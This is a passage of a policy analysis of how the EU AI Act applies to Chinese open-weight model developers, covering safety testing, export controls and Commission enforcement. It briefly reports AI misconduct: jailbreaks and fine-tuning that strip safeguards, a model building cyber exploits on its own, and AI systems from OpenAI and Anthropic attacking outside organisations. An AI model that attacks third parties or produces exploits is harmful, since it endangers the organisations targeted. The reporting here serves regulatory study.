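| Z.ai (GLM) | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Benchmark score for GLM-4.5 |
| MiniMax | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Tencent | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Baidu | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| StepFun | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

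A missing public record matters more for some of these items than for others. The training-content summary has to be public, so a company that keeps it private has not complied. But the Act doesn't require a company to publish its copyright policy, or set up a public register of representatives. A representative only has to show its mandate to the AI Office on request. The European contact named in a chatbot's privacy policy may not be the company's AI Act representative, because EU privacy law has its own requirement to appoint a representative.

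Model pages on Hugging Face offer little help in finding out which developers signed the Code. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a survey of the site, found that explicit references to the Act remain rare across all types of repository. The references mostly claim compliance or assign responsibility to whoever uses the model, and seldom explain how the developer complied. A Chinese model page that doesn't mention the Act is therefore typical of the site.

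In September 2025, DeepSeek published a short explanation of how its models work, which lists public information from the internet and data from third parties as the sources for pretraining. This general description falls far short of the EU template, which requires named datasets and domains.

Each company's duties depend on the model. Moonshot's are the clearest. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, so every ordinary duty already applies if the model is on the EU market. DeepSeek probably has the full set of duties for V4-Pro, whereas Tencent needs only a copyright policy and a summary of training content for Hy3, unless the model has systemic risk. Baidu released its open ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025, just before the August 2025 cut-off, so it has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

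### Safety testing in technical papers

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider can offer "alternative adequate means of compliance" instead of the Code. Chinese labs already publish some material that could serve this purpose, most obviously technical papers.

Of these developers, DeepSeek has published the most detailed safety information. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company added a safety report and was unusually frank about the model's weaknesses. It rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better with DeepSeek's risk-control system, which screens conversations. DeepSeek also acknowledged that users could jailbreak the model and that fine-tuning could undo its protections. The downloaded weights don't include the screening system, so the moderate rating is the one that applies to the open release.

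Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with an automated tool that generates hostile prompts, from plain harmful requests to multi-turn jailbreaks, and compared it with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Article 55 requires this kind of adversarial testing, but the test measures whether the model refuses, not what someone could do with it after removing the refusals. Z.ai reported that GLM-4.5 scored about 90% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mental health, privacy and bias. A high score shows little beyond the model's ability to recognise the safe answer. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a family of small models that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Companies that host Qwen can use it as an optional filter.

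Outside tests of a newer Z.ai model show why refusal scores and multiple-choice questions aren't enough. In a joint report of November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party write that an American developer tested the latest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) that September. The developer found that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US standards agency NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees want to reduce American dependence on Chinese AI, but these findings come from people who tested the model. If they are right, the European Commission could have grounds to treat the model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute, and Z.ai could not rebut that with a multiple-choice benchmark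 score.

### Pledges and voluntary frameworks

Chinese companies have also signed many voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models adversarially, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up safety teams. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared such commitments with those of Western companies and found enough agreement to provide an informal route towards international rules.

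Newer pacts are mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports a July pact on personal information whose participants include Baidu. In November, Alibaba, Tencent and 18 other organisations launched a convention with eight measures, including better security defences, internal oversight and protection of users' data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). These pacts cover finished products more than the underlying models, and joining one does not show that a company has complied with it.

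Z.ai has made a promise closer to the Code. According to MLex (2025), it was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, under which both it and Mistral promised to publish a safety framework. A good framework could cover much of the Code's first safety commitment.

A Chinese lab that wanted to write its own risk management framework could start from a Chinese example. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for advanced models that covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and loss of control, nearly the same list as the Code's. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. If a Chinese lab properly applied this framework to a model with its safeguards removed and sent the results to the AI Office, it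 would have a serious argument that it met the Act's requirements without signing the Code.

### China's own AI rules

These companies face binding rules at home. China has no general AI law, and the legislature has not published an official draft of one, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The main rules for chatbots are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.

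China's cybersecurity standards committee set out how the assessment works in a technical document issued in February 2024, which later became a national standard. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws a sample of 1,000, and its model must answer at least 90% of the sample acceptably. The company must also check samples of its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

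The first risks on the list of 31 concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as material that undermines state power. Information control is a central aim of China's AI regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Passing this test therefore proves little about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company also tests the service it offers in China, including any filters, and not necessarily the weights that Europeans download.

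The same document's rules on training data are more useful. They forbid developers to collect web pages whose owners have excluded crawlers through robots.txt, and require someone to be responsible for intellectual property. A lab that followed them would already have part of an EU copyright policy. It would still need to respect other machine-readable opt-outs and show that it had applied the rules to European websites.

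Chinese regulators enforce these rules. Digital Policy Alert records that on 6 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced the first results of an investigation into AI applications that involved Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Huawei. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes trial measures on ethics reviews that ten government agencies issued in April. China's system relies mainly on institutions reviewing their own work, and records of these reviews might help a lab show that it had assigned responsibility for risk.

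| What the company already has | What it could help to show under the EU Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests in a technical paper | Adversarial testing | Seldom measures dangerous abilities after retraining |
| Chinese industry pledges | Very little | No evidence that the company kept them |
| A framework on the Shanghai model | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Only useful if the lab applies it and reports the results |
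| Security assessment for a Chinese chatbot | Some testing, some control of data | Mostly about content; tests the service, not the weights |
| Compliance with Chinese rules on crawling | Part of a copyright policy | Covers only some opt-outs |
| Ethics review | Internal oversight | A company can review itself |

None of these replaces the training-content summary or the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The House committees cite public reports that someone breached several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If someone breached a European bank the same way, and the model had systemic risk, DeepSeek would need a way to learn of the attack and report it to the AI Office, regardless of what it had told Chinese regulators.

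### Why have they not signed?

No Chinese lab has given a confirmed public reason, so the explanations are inferences from circumstances. Some have better support than others.

**Signing offers little.** This explanation for not signing has the best support because it follows from the Code itself. A lab whose open models all qualify for the exemption has as little reason to sign as the Swiss team behind Apertus. But this can't be the whole explanation for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which probably have models that bring heavier duties.

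There is no good evidence that the Chinese developers earn too little in the EU to care about the Code. They have European customers, including Siemens for Alibaba, but don't seem to publish their EU revenue separately. MiniMax reported before its Hong Kong listing that more than 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China. That suggests foreign regulation matters to it, although the figure doesn't show how much came from Europe.

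Chinese developers may well not want to disclose their training data, particularly if the American distillation allegations are true. But staying out of the Code doesn't exempt them from publishing a summary of training content, and signing doesn't seem to make companies more forthcoming. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 language models for the German public sector, found that signatories were no more open than others about training data or computing costs.

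Some Chinese labs may not have signed because they don't expect a penalty. That is plausible for a lab with no office or assets in Europe, but nobody has shown that it influenced a decision. The Commission had been able to impose fines for only five weeks when the September list appeared, so who had signed by then doesn't tell us much.

In the Huxiu commentary, Zhang Ying suggests that signing the EU's labelling code and promoting open weights in Europe could prompt the Chinese government to restrict exports of advanced models. She offers no evidence that officials have discouraged anyone from signing. Z.ai's participation in the Seoul commitments suggests that China has no general ban on foreign safety pledges, though those commitments did not involve sending confidential reports to a foreign regulator.

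A more specific legal obstacle is Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A lab might worry that the AI Office counts as such a body when it asks for test results or training records. But the Act allows the office to ask for these whether or not the lab has signed the Code, so Article 36 better explains reluctance to cooperate than reluctance to sign.

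### Beijing's export controls

The Chinese government could affect European users more directly by limiting which models leave the country. In July 2026, news reports described talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The draft the government published on 16 October would restrict open releases much less than those reports suggested.

*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposed prohibitions would cover core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting restricted technologies requires a licence. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final list by early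 December.

Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Weights on Hugging Face today should therefore stay outside the controls, and European companies could keep running them. For new releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, with approval almost as soon as a company files. This promise presumably applies only to restricted technologies, since a company can't get a licence to export a prohibited one.

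| How a restricted model reaches Europe | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installed privately on a European customer's servers | Covered, probably with an ordinary licence |

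The controls would therefore cause the most trouble for a company such as Siemens if it wanted to run an unreleased Alibaba model on its own servers. Alibaba could get an automatic licence if it published the same weights for everyone.

Under a temporary rule in force since 16 October, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, which includes licensing them for use abroad. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Companies must give the recipient, destination and expected value on the registration form, which suits a private contract better than a free download available worldwide.

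On 22 October, Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relayed an announcement by an account linked to the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has yet to release, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after the rule took effect, but it isn't clear whether the company needed to register or whether it did.

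The draft's cybersecurity entries could still block an open release. They would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both without being designed for either. If officials applied these entries to general models, a lab with a model like Z.ai's could need a licence to publish it, or be unable to publish it at all. The ministry says that most of the entries have specific technical limits, so the effect on open releases depends heavily on where it sets them. It also plans to revise the list as technology changes, so a lab that gets an automatic licence for this year's open model may not get one for the next.

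## How can the Commission enforce the rules against open-weight developers?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from any provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, tell the provider to withdraw it, and impose fines. These powers all target the provider. They should work against Mistral, but they are much weaker against a lab with no staff or money in the EU, and they have little effect on copies of the weights that other people already hold.

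### The powers, from talks to fines

**Dialogue** comes first. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office has held technical talks with providers since 2025 and plans, if anything, to intensify them. The Act also allows but doesn't require a more formal "structured dialogue" before each of the steps below. If, during talks about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules.

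Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. The provider of an exempt open model has no technical documentation to hand over, but the Commission could still ask how much compute the provider used, or why it thinks its licence qualifies for the exemption.

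The AI Office can **evaluate a model** when that information is insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the office use outside experts and request access to the model. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests. With an open model, the office needs the developer's help only to test unreleased versions or safeguards on the developer's own service.

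The Commission's next step is to request measures under Article 93 of the Act. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", although it is the harsher measure.

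In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission act before it opens a case, including by keeping a model off the market. It needs only an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act. The legal basis looks weak. The Commission adopted the rules under Articles 92 and 101, which provide for it to set detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings about fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. A provider could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that lawmakers had not granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request withdrawal, and that an interim measure is only a faster way of doing so.

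The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The same maximum applies to companies that ignore a request or refuse access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these companies, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no lower tier. Those figures resemble the ones in Article 99 for misleading national authorities.

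The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit is higher, so the Commission could fine a lab with €100 million in turnover up to 15% of that amount. Alibaba's annual revenue is around a trillion yuan, so if the Commission counted the whole group, the maximum fine would be between €3 billion and €4 billion.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which add up until a company complies, but it doesn't expressly let the Commission impose them. A company that doesn't respond may therefore face only a single fine.

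The Commission can't search a model provider's offices. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that, unlike the EU's laws on large platforms, the Act gives the Commission no direct power to inspect premises or interview people, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority. That exception, which covers finished AI systems, is presumably why the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff, as McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

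### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, describes two kinds of request from the Commission. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions.

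Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. His firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU, so he knows the process first-hand but also has a commercial interest in companies taking it seriously.

The Commission did not identify the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report. No Chinese or European open-weight developer is known to have confirmed receiving a request or replying to one. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. A Chinese lab without a training-content summary would fit the Commission's description, but the Asian recipients could also be Japanese or Korean.

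The word "simple" may matter legally, because in EU competition law a company that ignores a simple request risks no fine until the Commission repeats the demand in a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, with a second request before any fine for not answering. Article 101 of the Act makes no such distinction, so the Commission could argue that ignoring one request is enough for a fine. But Article 91 requires the request to warn only about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company that was never warned about fines for not answering could reasonably complain.

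The Commission's known inquiries all concern closed American models. In October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems attacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that it has opened formal proceedings or fined anyone.

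### A lab that doesn't answer

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uploads the weights to Hugging Face under the MIT licence in December 2026. The lab has no office or representative in the EU and never notified the Commission. The AI Office sends it a request for information and gets no reply.

The lab has already broken the Act by failing to notify the Commission and to appoint a representative. Not answering the AI Office's request for information is a further infringement. The missing representative is also the office's main practical problem, because Article 91 requires only the provider or its representative to answer. The office can't make Hugging Face or a European customer answer for the lab.

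If a lab left a second request unanswered, the Commission could open proceedings, send the lab its findings, wait at least 21 days and impose a fine. Proving intent or negligence should be easy if the lab clearly received the requests. Collecting the fine would be harder, because the EU treaties leave enforcement to member states' courts. The lab would need to have assets in those countries that could be seized, such as a bank account or payments due from European customers. A Chinese court is very unlikely to collect a fine for a foreign regulator.

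The Commission still has five years to collect the fine, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period. A lab that expected to open a European office or sell to European companies in that time would have a reason to settle.

The AI Office could download the weights and test them. If it found a serious risk, it could request that the lab withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines these terms only for AI systems, where withdrawal means preventing further supply and recall means getting back or disabling what users already have. They presumably mean the same for models. The lab could withdraw its own upload by deleting a web page, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, and the MIT licence has no clause for revoking permission.

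In September a Commission spokesman, asked about the OpenAI incidents, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). The Commission could realistically do this with a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but a recall of published weights can amount to little more than a public warning.

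### What happens to the copies

Article 93 covers providers and mentions neither repositories nor hosts. The table shows what this means for copies of the lab's model.

| Where the copy is | Who could remove it | Can the Commission require it under Article 93? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's page on Hugging Face | The lab or Hugging Face | Yes, but only of the lab |
| Copies and quantised versions uploaded by others | The uploader or Hugging Face | No |
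| A Chinese repository such as ModelScope | The lab or the repository | Only of the lab, and only as far as the EU market is concerned |
| File-sharing networks | Nobody, in practice | No |
| A cloud company that sells access | The cloud company | No |
| A European company's own servers | That company | No |

Hugging Face hosts models that others upload. It is not their provider, but it has duties as a host under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Anyone, including the Commission, can notify a host of illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. It is unclear whether weights count as illegal content just because their developer never notified the Commission or appointed a representative. The argument that they do would be stronger if the Commission had found the model dangerous and asked the lab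 to withdraw it.

Hugging Face might well cooperate without a legal fight. It has a large office in Paris, and in 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a hateful message board. But removing the lab's page would leave the modified copies online, because they have different names and files. Someone would have to find each of them, and users could upload more.

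**Cloud hosts** are in a similar position. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A European cloud company that sells access to the lab's model seems to do this. But Chapter V places no duties on companies that distribute other people's models, and the Act's rules for distributors cover only AI systems. The host could therefore keep selling access after the lab had withdrawn the model, unless the host had modified it heavily enough to become a provider itself.

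**European companies** that run the model on their own servers can generally keep using it. If they build a dangerous product on it, national authorities can act against the product. The rules for high-risk systems will add some pressure from December 2027, because companies will have to document the high-risk systems they build, which will be difficult if the model's developer doesn't answer questions.

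Companies building on a model can also report its developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which accepts complaints about missing documentation and other breaches of Articles 53 to 55. But switching to another model would usually be quicker for the company than waiting for the Commission to get an answer from an unresponsive lab.

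After a withdrawal, the Commission might try to shift responsibility to companies that build the model into new products. It already treats them as providers when a developer has clearly excluded the EU market. But that rule is for models the developer never supplied in the EU, and applying it to lawfully downloaded copies would stretch it considerably.

### The cases against DeepSeek's app

A European regulator has already dealt with a Chinese developer that denied being subject to EU law. In late January 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared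 from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, took longer. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to remove its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove the app in Germany, and it is unclear whether either did so as a result. Neither case is known to have ended in a fine.

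DeepSeek has been more cooperative since. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek, which a year earlier had denied being subject to European law, offered binding commitments to improve the warnings.

The privacy cases show how a regulator can get around an unresponsive company by going to the businesses that distribute its product. The AI Office could try the same with Hugging Face, but model weights are harder to block than phone apps. Two companies control most app downloads, and an app stops working if its developer's servers shut down, whereas people can get weights without an app store and run them without the developer. Throughout the Italian dispute, anyone in Italy could still download R1 and run it without sending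 data to China. When the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, it exempted open models that people run locally with no connection to the company.

The data protection authorities also had the advantage that any national authority could open a case. Under Chapter V, only the AI Office can act against a lab (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and it cannot act against R1 or most other models from that period until August 2027.

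The AI Act also makes DeepSeek's chatbot easier to regulate than its weights. The AI Office now supervises most chatbots of this kind, and EU product rules let authorities restrict access to a website in serious cases when nothing else works, but there is no equivalent power for a model.

### Is enforcement unfair to Mistral?

The Commission's powers formally apply to a provider wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In practice, Mistral can't ignore a request or a fine, because its headquarters, most of its staff and many of its customers are in the EU. A Chinese lab with no European business can ignore both and still have its models on European servers within hours of release, which gives it an advantage over Mistral if compliance costs money.

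For ordinary models, the difference is smaller than this suggests, because a copyright policy, a training-content summary and some documentation cost little compared with training a large model. Enforcement against Mistral has also been light so far. The company apparently published its training-content summary for the smallest Ministral 3 model about eight months late, with no known penalty.

The Commission also has leverage over some Chinese developers. Alibaba has data centres in Germany and owns AliExpress, a shopping site the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. In 2025 AliExpress gave the Commission binding commitments on how it handles illegal products. Alibaba would therefore lose far more by ignoring the AI Office than would a start-up that only uploads weights. The Commission has at least signalled that it will look at such companies, and McNeil's report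 lists DeepSeek among those the AI Office will monitor.

Compliance can also help Mistral sell its models. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies taking on serious risks through Chinese AI tools or open-source software that relies on them. A bank's compliance department may prefer a supplier that is based in Paris and answers its questions. But this matters less to customers who mainly care about price, such as the Estonian company that switched to DeepSeek.

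The complaint is most convincing for open models with systemic risk. If Mistral had to keep a dangerous model's weights private while a Chinese lab published an equally dangerous one, Mistral would lose business for a small gain in safety. This is a good reason for the Commission to pursue foreign labs as seriously as Mistral, but a weaker reason to relax Mistral's duties. Another dangerous open model would still add to the risk if it was better at some harmful task than the models already available.

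### Can the AI Office keep up?

In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026. Three days later, McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It isn't clear whether these figures overlap. Before the expansion, Christoph called the office significantly under-resourced. He cited a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

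Critics also think the office waits too long for companies to come forward. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, though perhaps not before the public found out. In November, Pour Demain and two other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines.

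The AI Office has acted at least as fast as the Commission usually does. It sent its first requests three weeks after getting the power to make them. The Digital Services Act's rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months. But it did not impose its first fine, €120 million on X, until December 2025. A similar pace would put the first fine over a general-purpose model in late 2028.

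That might be acceptable for a missing document, but it is far too slow to stop a dangerous open release. The Commission's best chance of stopping one is before the weights are public, either during training, if the lab has notified it, or while the model is available only through an API. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and Mistral waited 23 days with Large 4. Providers get 21 days to answer preliminary findings, which is longer than Moonshot's interval and nearly as long as Mistral's. An emergency measure is the only formal power fast enough to prevent such a release, but it has the weakest legal basis.
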